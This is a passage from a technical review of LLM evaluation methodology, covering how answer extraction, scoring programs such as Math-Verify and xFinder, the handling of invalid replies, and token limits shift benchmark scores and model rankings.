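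The 15 additional examples taught Qwen2.5 to write the marker. This greatly raised its mathematics score under the rule, but its score under the second request fell slightly.

Conditional accuracy supports this explanation. With one example, only 3.5% of Qwen2.5's replies were valid under the rule, but about 86% of those (3.0 / 3.5) were correct, almost the same as the 86.9% from the second request.

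An explicit instruction about the answer format nearly closed the gap. With one example and the instruction, Qwen2.5 scored 83.3% with the rule and 83.4% with the second request. The close match is also some evidence that the second request mostly extracted existing answers, since solving each problem again would probably have produced a different score. However, Qwen2.5's second-request score was 3.5 points lower with the instruction than without it, while Llama's was 1.6 points higher.

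### Models trained to find the answer

A separate model can also extract the answer. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 19 small models to do this. Each received a question, a reply and the allowed answers, and had to return the answer given in the reply or "No valid answer". The latter option lets the extractor report a missing answer instead of having to choose one.

The training set had 26,900 examples. GPT-4 labelled each reply twice, using different prompts, and people checked the disagreements and all the mathematics questions. On new tasks and replies from a different set of models, the smallest extractor, with 0.5 billion parameters, extracted the answer correctly 93.4% of the time. The best existing set of text patterns managed 74.4%, and GPT-4 without special training 69.6%. An extractor with 8 billion parameters did only slightly better than the smallest one,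 at 95.2%.

Extraction errors don't always affect the score, because a wrong reply is usually still marked wrong when a rule misreads it. The 0.5-billion-parameter extractor led to the correct verdict on 97.5% of replies, compared with 88.7% for the best text patterns. But the patterns could fail badly on individual models. Llama 3 8B scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on GSM8K under three evaluation programs, and 80.2% with xFinder.

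By 2026, some evaluators were using general models to extract answers, without special training. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) replaced the patterns for each benchmark with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 because reasoning models often did not follow the requested format. It also kept the original replies, so others can rescore them with another extractor.

Whether an evaluator should go to this trouble depends on what the score is for. Yu, Zheng and colleagues argue that a test of knowledge and reasoning should not penalize format. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a benchmark of regional knowledge in 91 languages. They ask for an answer letter and admit that this may mix knowledge with instruction-following, but they consider instruction-following a minimum requirement for a useful model.

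### Replacing a missing answer with a random one

In the original procedure described in *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the program looks for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both patterns fail, it picks one of the options at random, so an unreadable reply can still be scored as correct.

With k options and a valid-response rate V, this raises strict accuracy S by an average of (1 − V) / k. If a quarter of the replies to ten-option questions are unreadable, the gain is

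0.25 × 1/10 = 0.025, or 2.5 points

Failure rates this high do occur. *ABCD* adapted the two patterns to look for the full text of an option instead of a letter, and measured how often each one matched on MMLU-Pro. The first matched 99.75% of replies from Nemotron-Cascade-8B but only 72.75% from R1-Qwen3-8B, often because R1-Qwen3-8B left out spaces. The second matched another 1.92% of R1-Qwen3-8B's replies, leaving 25.3% unmatched. Picking a random option for each unmatched reply would add about 2.5 points to its score and almost nothing to Nemotron's.

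*ABCD* instead searched the rest of the reply for an option and then fell back on the last sentence, so it needed a random answer only once. It also quotes a third pattern from MMLU-Pro's code that takes the last standalone letter from A to J. With that pattern, the code would choose at random less often than the paper's description implies, but it could mistake a stray letter for the answer.

Random answers don't recover the answers the model chose. If R1-Qwen3-8B had chosen correctly in 60% of its unmatched replies, a rule that extracted those choices would have added about 15 points, compared with 2.5 from random answers. Random answers would also give a model that never wrote a readable answer a score of about 11%, slightly above 10% because 17% of MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options.

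## The Open LLM Leaderboard's corrected mathematics scores

To score a multiple-choice answer, a program only has to extract a letter. A correct mathematics answer can take many forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 or `\frac{1}{2}`, so the program has to extract the answer, interpret it and decide whether it equals the reference. From June 2024 to February 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, used a program with faults at all three steps to help rank thousands of models on its public Open LLM Leaderboard.

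### How the leaderboard graded a solution

The leaderboard averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. One of them contained the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH, the set of competition problems, covering seven topics from prealgebra to number theory. A typical problem defines an operation # by three rules and asks for 11 # 5:

- r # 0 = r
- r # s = s # r
- (r + 1) # s = (r # s) + s + 1

The first two rules give 0 # 5 = 5. The third rule adds 5 + 1 = 6 each time the first number increases by 1, so 11 # 5 = 5 + 11 × 6 = 71.

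According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the prompt included five worked examples, but the leaderboard's documentation and the output of a user's test run in the forum thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores* both give the number as four. The model had to end its reply with wording from earlier work on Google's mathematics model Minerva: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The program extracted the answer from this text, converted it to a symbolic expression with the software library SymPy, and compared it with the correct answer.

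A model that solved the problem but did not end with the expected sentence scored zero. One correct reply ended "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars", but the scoring program did not extract answers from `\boxed{}`, so it found no answer.

### Finding, reading and comparing

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the program with a new one called Math-Verify. These examples show what changed at each step:

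| Step | Example | Old program | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "So it's 1/9" | no answer | 1/9 |
| Reading it | "The final answer is 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. I hope it is correct." | 0 | the full equation |
| Reading it | 100% | no answer | 1 |
| Comparing it | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |
| Comparing it | k = 1 and 1 | different | equal |

Only the first row shows a format failure by the model. The reply with the equation used the required closing sentence, but the program misread it. The old program often returned "no answer" both when it misread a reply and when the model ignored the format, so counting every "no answer" as a format failure would overstate how often models ignored the format.

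Math-Verify searches a reply with a series of text patterns, starting with the most specific. If a pattern matches more than once, Math-Verify tries the last match first. It takes as the answer the first match it can convert to a mathematical expression. It then compares this answer with the reference as text, as numbers within a set tolerance, and by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero.

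If a grader accepted every equivalent form, a model asked to solve an inequality could get credit for restating it in different symbols without solving it. For this reason, when the reference answer is an interval such as (1, 2), Math-Verify by default rejects the equivalent inequality 1 < x < 2.

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* documentation presents the program as the most accurate of three evaluators on MATH. Math-Verify gave a score of 13.3%, compared with 12.9% from the Qwen developers' evaluator and 8.0% from lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used. But a higher score doesn't prove better grading, since a program that accepted every reply would give 100%. The individual corrections in the table are better evidence of Math-Verify's accuracy.

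### What the correction changed

Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores nearly tripled, mainly because DeepSeek models usually put their answers in boxes.

If a score more than doubles, more than half of the answers now marked correct previously scored zero. For DeepSeek, the share was almost two thirds.

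The top 20 for mathematics changed substantially, and Nvidia's AceMath models now lead it. The top four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but many other models moved up 200 places or more. Mathematics made up one sixth of the overall score, so a model that gained 30 points on it gained 5 points overall.

Hugging Face did not publish how much of the 4.66 points came from each fault. The largest gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points). The two topics contain 500 of the 1,324 problems and account for about 39 of the 61 newly credited answers. Hugging Face suggests that these topics gained the most because their answers are often sets or matrices, which the old program handled badly.

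Scores may also have risen more on algebra and prealgebra because models solve more of these problems, which leaves more correct answers to recover. In the user's test run, the 1.5-billion-parameter AceMath scored 54% on algebra and 50% on prealgebra, but between 10% and 30% on the other five topics. Some models gained nearly 90 points on one of the two algebra topics, so the old program must have rejected almost all of their correct answers. Trouble with sets and matrices is unlikely to explain so large a gain, but a different closing sentence could.

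The corrected ranking was used only briefly. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard had been retired, and Hugging Face now lists it as archived.

### Was the closing sentence part of the test?

The problem was already visible when this version of the leaderboard launched. In the launch post, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face's maintainers noted that chat models sometimes scored much lower on MATH than their base models. They took this as a sign that some chat training harms mathematical ability by making models too wordy.

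In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* why this 72-billion-parameter model had done so much worse than its base version. The maintainers replied that it gave good answers but did not copy the format of the examples. They said the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models had the same problem and scored zero on most answers. The problem therefore affected large models too, and instruction tuning may have made it worse, since a tuned model may keep to the answer style it learned in training.

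The maintainers at first defended the penalty, saying they expected good models to follow a format shown in examples. SandInTheDunes objected that a good answer is what matters to real users. The maintainers replied that users also need models to follow examples, for instance when they want data in a particular layout.

In October, ChuckMcSneed asked about the same model in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, and the maintainers softened their position. They said the test measured both mathematics and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but that they might loosen the format requirements to focus on mathematics. By February 2025, Hugging Face considered it a problem to mark correct answers wrong because of their format if the aim was to measure mathematical skill.

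The original rule is easiest to defend when another program has to use the answer. If that program copies whatever follows "Final answer is" into a spreadsheet, a reply ending in `\boxed{5}` leaves the cell empty, however good the reasoning was. Examples are a normal way to specify a format, and every model's prompt included the same ones. A model that always boxes its answers may also fail to follow other formats that a user demonstrates.

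But a model can be good at mathematics without ending its answer in the required sentence. Someone choosing a model to explain algebra to students would learn little from a zero given to correct work. The leaderboard also measured format-following separately with IFEval, another of its six benchmarks. An explicit instruction may be enough to fix the format, as it nearly was for Qwen2.5 7B in Pushkin and colleagues' test on school-level problems.

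The original rule would have been easier to defend if the leaderboard had presented the result as a combined score for format and mathematics. A model scores 30% if it keeps the format in 40% of replies and is right in 75% of those replies. A model that always keeps the format and is right 30% of the time gets the same score. These models have very different strengths, but a column headed "MATH" does not distinguish them. Neither position in the dispute justifies the reading and comparison errors, which penalized models that had followed the format.

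### When the answer has to run

The case for counting unreadable answers as failures is stronger in ArgGYM, the benchmark of defeasible reasoning. Deveci and colleagues define success as meeting a task's full output requirement. In six of the twelve tasks, the model must write instructions for changing a formal theory, and a program carries them out to check whether they have the intended effect. If the program can't read an instruction, it can't test the change, so the whole answer scores zero.

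In the other six tasks, the format requirement rarely caused a right answer to be marked wrong. Deveci and colleagues classified 11,671 failed answers to these tasks from 20 model configurations, which did not include the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In 82.6% of them, the model had made a wrong judgment. Only six answers had the right content in the wrong layout.

Another 10.4% were truncated, unreadable or had no answer region, and some of these may have contained correct reasoning. Most of the unreadable ones (631 of 782) came from a task that asks the model to translate a description into a formal theory. It is reasonable to count those answers as failures because writing readable syntax is a large part of that task, whereas writing a closing sentence is not part of solving an algebra problem.

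### The same Qwen3 replies under three scorers

Mathematics scores in other evaluations could still depend on the scoring program after the leaderboard replaced its own. In May 2026, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reported a gap of about 20 points between two scorers on identical replies from Qwen3 8B and 14B with thinking mode on. The replies covered MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a 30-problem competition. Each model answered every problem eight times.

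The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3's training had taught it to box its answers. The analysis compared three scorers. Scorer A looks for the "Answer:" line and compares the text after light tidying. Scorer B does the same but also accepts a boxed answer. Scorer C is Math-Verify. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Test | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
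| Qwen3 8B | MATH-500 | 18.6 | 78.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | AIME 2024 | 5.0 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | AIME 2025 | 2.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | MATH-500 | 35.1 | 71.7 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | AIME 2024 | 2.1 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | AIME 2025 | 2.9 | 68.8 | 70.4 |

On MATH-500, extending extraction to accept boxed answers added 59.6 points for the 8B model and 36.7 for the 14B model. Moving from B to C added another 18.2 and 22.8 points, which make up the gap of about 20 points. The analysis attributes this second gain to equivalence checking, because Math-Verify treats 2√2 and √8 as equal, as it does 0.5 and 1/2.

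The division is imperfect because Math-Verify also uses its own method to find answers, but the AIME results support it. AIME answers are whole numbers, which have few alternative forms, and the step from B to C added only 1 to 3 points there.

Some of the recovered answers may need rechecking. In one example, the reference answer is (x − 1)² and the model answered x² − 2x + 1. The two expressions are equal, but if the problem asked for a factorization, the model did not give one.

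### Smaller models and the unfamiliar answer line

In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an earlier post from the same project, Sang, Xu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. They counted replies in which the model boxed the correct answer but the scorer missed it because it looked only for the "Answer:" line. The share of such replies fell with model size, from 18.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 9.5% for 8B, 3.9% for 14B and 2.7% for 32B. Sang and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to adopt an unfamiliar format.

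The next table shows accuracy in percent over all three tests. The last column combines the models' separate scores from prompts that asked for a boxed answer, weighted by the number of problems.

| Parameters | "Answer:" line requested | With missed boxes added | Box requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 35.6 | 53.7 | 74.7 |
| 8 billion | 55.2 | 64.8 | 74.4 |
| 14 billion | 48.5 | 52.4 | 77.1 |
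| 32 billion | 48.4 | 51.1 | 76.1 |

Missed boxes explain about half of the loss for the two smaller models, but only 10% to 14% of it for the two larger ones. Sang and colleagues conclude that the "Answer:" prompt also made the models reason worse.

The later results suggest that strict scoring is another possible explanation for much of the remaining loss. The scorer for the "Answer:" prompt required an exact text match, while the one for boxes accepted some equivalent forms. In the May 2026 comparison, accepting equivalent forms alone raised MATH-500 scores by about 20 points. Re-scoring the "Answer:" replies with Math-Verify would show how much of the loss comes from scoring.

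### A training gain that depends on the scorer

The choice of scorer can also change whether training seems to improve accuracy. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* includes a version of Qwen3 8B trained to reason more briefly. This version also used plainer notation and wrote the "Answer:" line more often. On MATH-500, training appeared to raise accuracy by 66.4 points under scorer A and 7.6 points under scorer B, but to lower it by 3.4 points under Math-Verify.

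Math-Verify caused part of the apparent loss. With its default settings, it missed some unboxed, non-numeric answers, such as "Answer: Evelyn", even though the model had followed the prompt. A second pass that read the "Answer:" line recovered 129 of the 4,000 replies and raised the trained model's score to 96.2%, within one percentage point of the untrained model's score under the same two-pass scoring.

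## Dropping, counting or crediting invalid replies

Even a good extraction rule leaves some replies without an allowed answer, and the evaluator must decide how to score them. Counting them as wrong gives strict accuracy, and dropping them gives conditional accuracy. An evaluator can also credit them at the rate expected from guessing, or credit all of them to find the highest possible score. When two models, languages or prompts produce different shares of invalid replies, this choice can change which one scores higher.

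### Eight models in six Indian languages

Swastik R (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, tested eight models on 980 science and mathematics questions about images. The models received each question in English and in machine translations into three Indo-Aryan languages (Hindi, Bengali and Marathi) and three Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu and Kannada), with the same images.

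With invalid replies counted as wrong, every model lost more accuracy in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones. The table shows this gap in percentage points under four treatments, followed by the share of invalid replies in each family:

| Model | Counted as wrong | Dropped | Credited at chance | All credited | Invalid, Indo-Aryan | Invalid, Dravidian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
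| Aya-Vision 8B | 13.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | −19.1 | 21.9% | 54.3% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | −1.5 | 23.5% | 29.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −1.4 | 17.3% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 18.9% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 2.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −3.6 | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.9% | 7.5% |
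| Gemma 3 27B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1% | 5.8% |

About two-thirds of Aya-Vision's 13.2-point gap disappears when its invalid replies are dropped or credited at chance. Most of the other gaps also shrink but keep their direction. Qwen2.5-VL 32B's gap grows because it failed the format slightly more often in the Indo-Aryan languages.

Suppose that a share r of the invalid replies contained a right answer, and that r was the same in both families. If the invalid shares are u for the Dravidian languages and v for the Indo-Aryan ones, the gap is

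gap = strict gap − r × (u − v)

For Aya-Vision, the gap between the Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages is 13.2 − r × 32.4 points, where r is the share of invalid replies that were right. The gap disappears at r = 41% and reaches about −19 points if every invalid reply was right. But Aya-Vision's valid replies were right only about 34% of the time in the Indo-Aryan languages and 30% in the Dravidian ones. For the gap to disappear, its invalid replies would have to be right more often than its valid ones, or right more often in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones. A gap of a few points is therefore most likely.

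The chance rate of 28.4% is generous, because 218 of the questions ask for a number that a model could hardly guess. For the multiple-choice questions, the extraction rule recognised only the Latin letters A to D. It counted an option letter in Tamil script or the written-out text of an option as invalid, so some of the invalid replies probably contain clear answers. Reading a sample of them would give a better estimate of r than any fixed assumption.

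None of these treatments helps when the program marks a valid reply wrong. The program could not mark any answer correct on 84 of the questions, including 69 yes-or-no questions. On another 114, translation changed the text of the options, for example by adding a space to "6cm", so the answers no longer matched the reference. Swastik R estimates that this inflated the drop in scores from English to the Indian languages by up to 9.2 points for models run through online services.

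### How the choice affects other comparisons

Swastik R also asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B to think step by step, translating the instruction into each language. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points:

| Language | Invalid, direct prompt | Invalid, reasoning prompt | Change in strict accuracy | Change in conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.6% | 0.5% | −1.8 | −5.2 |
| Hindi | 10.6% | 23.6% | −9.2 | −5.5 |
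| Bengali | 20.4% | 33.8% | −14.4 | −13.4 |
| Marathi | 20.8% | 17.1% | +3.3 | +2.3 |
| Tamil | 23.1% | 17.3% | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Telugu | 27.0% | 28.7% | −4.1 | −4.9 |
| Kannada | 16.5% | 33.6% | −11.4 | −7.7 |

In Tamil, reasoning seems to help slightly if invalid replies count as wrong and to hurt slightly if the evaluator drops them. In Bengali and Kannada, it hurts either way. Using the same decomposition as in the invented example, invalid replies account for about 5 of the 14 points lost in Bengali and half of the loss in Kannada.

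The English result may have a different cause. The rule took the first standalone letter from A to D as the answer. Long English reasoning usually contains one, if only the word "A", whereas reasoning in Bengali script may contain no Latin letters. The rule could therefore misread an English reply but extract nothing from a Bengali one, which would explain why so few English replies were counted as invalid. Confirming this would require reading the replies.

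When Swastik R removed the images, strict accuracy fell by 15.5 points in English but by only 4.9 to 9.7 points in the Indian languages. Without images, about a quarter of the English replies contained a refusal phrase such as "I don't", and the invalid rate rose to 24.8%. Among valid replies, the English loss was 7.3 points, within the range for the Indian languages, so the larger drop in strict accuracy may not mean that the model relied on images more in English.

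The treatment of invalid replies even determines whether the 7-billion or the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scores higher in English. The smaller model leads by 1 point in strict accuracy (51.3% to 50.3%), but the larger one leads by 9 points in conditional accuracy (63.9% to 54.9%). Neither measure shows which model is better, because Swastik R scored them with different programs. Only the larger model's program could credit English answers to the 114 questions with altered options. These questions make up 11.6% of the test, enough to explain the larger model's entire 9-point lead.

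### Two readable replies out of a thousand

Some published benchmarks drop invalid replies by default. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. In one task, the model matches the description of a software flaw to a category in a standard list. Gemma 4 31B gave a readable category in 2 of 1,000 replies, and both were right. The benchmark's own method therefore scored it at 100%, while its strict accuracy was 0.2%.

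Many of the other replies were empty or repeated a number until they ended. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standardised prompts, settings and scoring, Gemma scored 70.9%. Neither treatment of the original replies could have produced a score close to that, because almost none contained an answer.

On a multiple-choice test about security threats, the treatment changes the order of the models. The valid-response rates here follow from the two published scores:

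| Model | Valid-response rate | Conditional accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 90% | 74.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86% | 70.2% | 60.4% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 74% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 66.1% | 24.7% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 84% | 32.9% | 27.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B has twice the conditional accuracy of Foundation-Sec 8B but a lower strict accuracy. Foundation-Sec 8B is therefore the better choice for automated use with this exact prompt, but if the prompt can be changed, it is probably better to try repairing Llama's format first.

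Berriche and colleagues found the most widespread effect in AthenaBench's vulnerability-scoring task, where the model describes a flaw with a code from which a program calculates its severity. The result is not an accuracy but a measure of closeness:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − D / 7.7)

D is the average difference between the severity implied by the model's code and the reference severity. The benchmark left unreadable codes out of this average. Berriche and colleagues included them, assigning each the maximum difference, which lowered the scores of nine of the ten models. Those nine fell by a median of 55.9 points, and the largest fall was 85.4.

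If the maximum difference is 7.7, an unreadable code scores zero, and the new score is the old one multiplied by the valid-response rate. A fall of 55.9 points then means that at least 55.9% of the model's replies were invalid. This treatment is harsher than counting the reply as a wrong code, which usually earns partial credit. A model that was off by 2 on average would still score 74. An evaluator who scores by closeness has to decide how wrong a missing answer is, and the maximum difference is only one defensible choice.

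Scores with different denominators can also appear side by side. Gemma's 100% on the category task appears next to its 9.5% on another benchmark, SecEval, which counts every question. With standardised prompts and scoring, Gemma scores higher on SecEval (78.3%) than on the category task (70.9%).

### What else disappears with a dropped reply

Dropping an invalid reply can also mean discarding valid ones. In the test of responsibility and blame, Yu and colleagues also compared how models and people ranked the characters in each story. They left out every story in which the model gave an invalid reply about any character. With the reasoning prompt, Llama 3.2 1B gave valid replies 83% of the time. If its failures were independent, only about 58% of stories with three characters would remain.

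A model's valid replies may also cover a different mix of subjects from the full test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and compared 15 open models. The order of 29.5% of model pairs changed between science questions and questions on art and sports. If one model's invalid replies are mostly to science questions, its conditional accuracy will be based on a smaller share of science questions than other models' scores, and that alone could change its rank.

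### Shorter replies that seem more accurate

In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) studied whether having models leave out small words such as "the" and "of" saves money. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences in one prompt and in this clipped style in another. Both prompts required a last line beginning "Answer:".

On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the clipped style seemed to raise the accuracy of Gemma 4 E4B, a model with roughly 4 billion effective parameters, by 35.3 points. But its valid-response rate also rose, from 49% to 88%:

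| | Full sentences | Clipped style |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-response rate | 49.2% | 87.9% |
| Strict accuracy | 36.5% | 71.9% |
| Conditional accuracy | 74.2% | 81.8% |
| Bounds on accuracy | 36.5% to 87.3% | 71.9% to 84.0% |

By the same decomposition, about 30 of the 35 points come from validity. The bounds for full sentences contain the range for the clipped style, so we can't tell from these replies which style makes the model more accurate.

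Adeyemi and colleagues attribute such gains to shorter replies being easier to parse. Truncation may also have contributed. Full-sentence replies were limited to 400 tokens, which is tight for a worked mathematics problem, and the answer came on the last line. Adeyemi and colleagues report how often some models reached the 300-token limit for the clipped style, but they don't report this for full sentences.

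They decided not to claim any gain from shorter writing where the valid-response rate with full sentences was below 95%. Of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and method, 45 fell below this threshold.

The rule is a sensible screen, but some gains that pass it could still come from recovered answers. At a valid-response rate of 95%, these could add as much as 5 points. Gemma gained 3.4 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, without falling below the threshold. A stricter test is whether the gain is larger than the share of invalid replies in the baseline, because better parsing can't explain all of a gain that large.

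### When a direct prompt also produces reasoning

A comparison of prompts can mislead even when every reply is readable. The gain from chain-of-thought is the accuracy with a reasoning prompt minus the accuracy with a direct one, but many models reason in writing even when prompted only for an answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, and found nothing to prevent such reasoning in 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed.

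They tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K, the problems in MATH-500 with numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Every model answered each question in three ways:

- With chain-of-thought, the prompt asked the model to think step by step.
- For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working.
- For a forced answer, the prompt was the same, but the evaluators wrote `\boxed{` at the start of the reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

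The researchers repeated all this with 24 prompt templates. When they requested only the answer, 43% of replies to each mathematics test and 32% of those to BIG-Bench Hard were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K, this share ranged from 0% to 100% across the models, with 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4% for Qwen3.5 9B. The researchers used a judge model to check 2,525 of the replies for reasoning steps. It detected one in 63% of the long GSM8K replies and 68% of the long MATH-500 replies, but in at most 1% of short replies.

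On each of the three tests, measuring gains against forced answers instead of requested ones changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. Switching to another template changed the order in only 4% to 8% of pairs.

The effect was especially large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought raised its MATH-500 score by 2.7 points compared with requesting only an answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. The model gave long replies to 79% of the requests for only an answer.

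A simple model of the requested score explains the difference. Let C be the accuracy with chain-of-thought, F the accuracy of forced answers and w the share of long replies to the request. If long replies are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the requested accuracy is

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

and the gain over requested answers is

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

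For Qwen4-Max, this predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction is approximate, and it failed on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many answers there are long names, so a long reply did not reliably indicate reasoning.

Whether reasoning appears to help larger models more also depends on the baseline. On MATH-500, the gain from reasoning rose with size in seven of eight model series when measured against requested answers, but in only four when measured against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six series against requested answers and in all eight against forced ones.

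Even the effect of solved examples depended on the baseline. Adding five solved questions to the prompt lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points when answers were requested and raised it by 2.9 points when they were forced. The examples showed only answers, and they largely stopped the models from reasoning, cutting the share of long replies from 44% to 4%.

Format failures can distort the measured gain from chain-of-thought. On GSM8K, a Qwen3.5 model with 125 billion parameters almost never reasoned when asked for an answer alone, but it left out the required box in about 81% of those replies. Chain-of-thought scored 85.4 points higher than these replies when scoring required the box, and 56.8 points higher when scoring also accepted unboxed answers. The gain was about 46 points with either scoring method when the baseline was forced answers, which began inside a box.

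When a model reasons without being asked, the apparent gain from chain-of-thought can depend on the token limit for direct answers. If the limit is generous, the unrequested reasoning raises the direct score, and chain-of-thought seems to add little. With a limit of 10 tokens, as in Hariprasad's medical test, the model runs out of tokens before it answers, and this format failure makes chain-of-thought seem to add a lot.

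Forcing a direct answer can also affect scores. Qwen3.6 35B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for only the answer and 50.7% when forced to give one by having its reply started for it. It rarely reasoned when asked for only the answer, so starting its reply must have changed its answers in some way other than by preventing reasoning. Ariel and colleagues advise measuring against whichever kind of direct answer the model will give in use, and reporting the share of long replies.

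### A reporting table for two prompts

Scores are much easier to interpret when the evaluator publishes the settings with them. In the cybersecurity audit, SecEval's official limit of five tokens was below the minimum that GPT-5.4's host accepted. Every request returned an error message, and the extraction rule took stray letters in these messages as answers, which gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. On another benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the reference and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the right letter.

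The next table extends the invented example of a small model that answers 1,000 two-choice questions. The last column shows the result after the evaluator reran the 240 truncated replies to the reasoning prompt with a higher limit. Of these, 230 now had an answer, and 161 of those were right.

| | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt | Reasoning prompt, truncated replies rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 512 | 512 | 2,048 |
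| Valid-response rate | 98.0% | 70.0% | 93.0% |
| Strict accuracy | 58.8% | 52.5% | 68.6% |
| Conditional accuracy | 60.0% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Bounds on accuracy | 58.8% to 60.8% | 52.5% to 82.5% | 68.6% to 75.6% |
| Truncated without an answer | 0.5% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Finished but unreadable | 1.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Direct replies over 16 tokens | 12.0% | does not apply | does not apply |
| Extraction rule | last line reads "Answer: yes" or "Answer: no" | same | same |

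At 512 tokens, the bounds do not show which prompt makes the model more accurate. The truncation rate shows that most of the missing answers need more tokens rather than a better rule. After the rerun, the lowest possible score with reasoning is 68.6%, which is above the highest possible score with the direct prompt, 60.8%.

The measured gain is 68.6 − 58.8 = 9.8 points. Since 12% of the direct replies were long, some of them probably contained reasoning. Dividing the measured gain by 0.88 gives an estimated gain of 11.1 points over answers with no room for reasoning. But if the model will run in a program that stops every reply at 512 tokens and can't use unreadable replies, the direct prompt is the better choice, by 58.8% to 52.5%.
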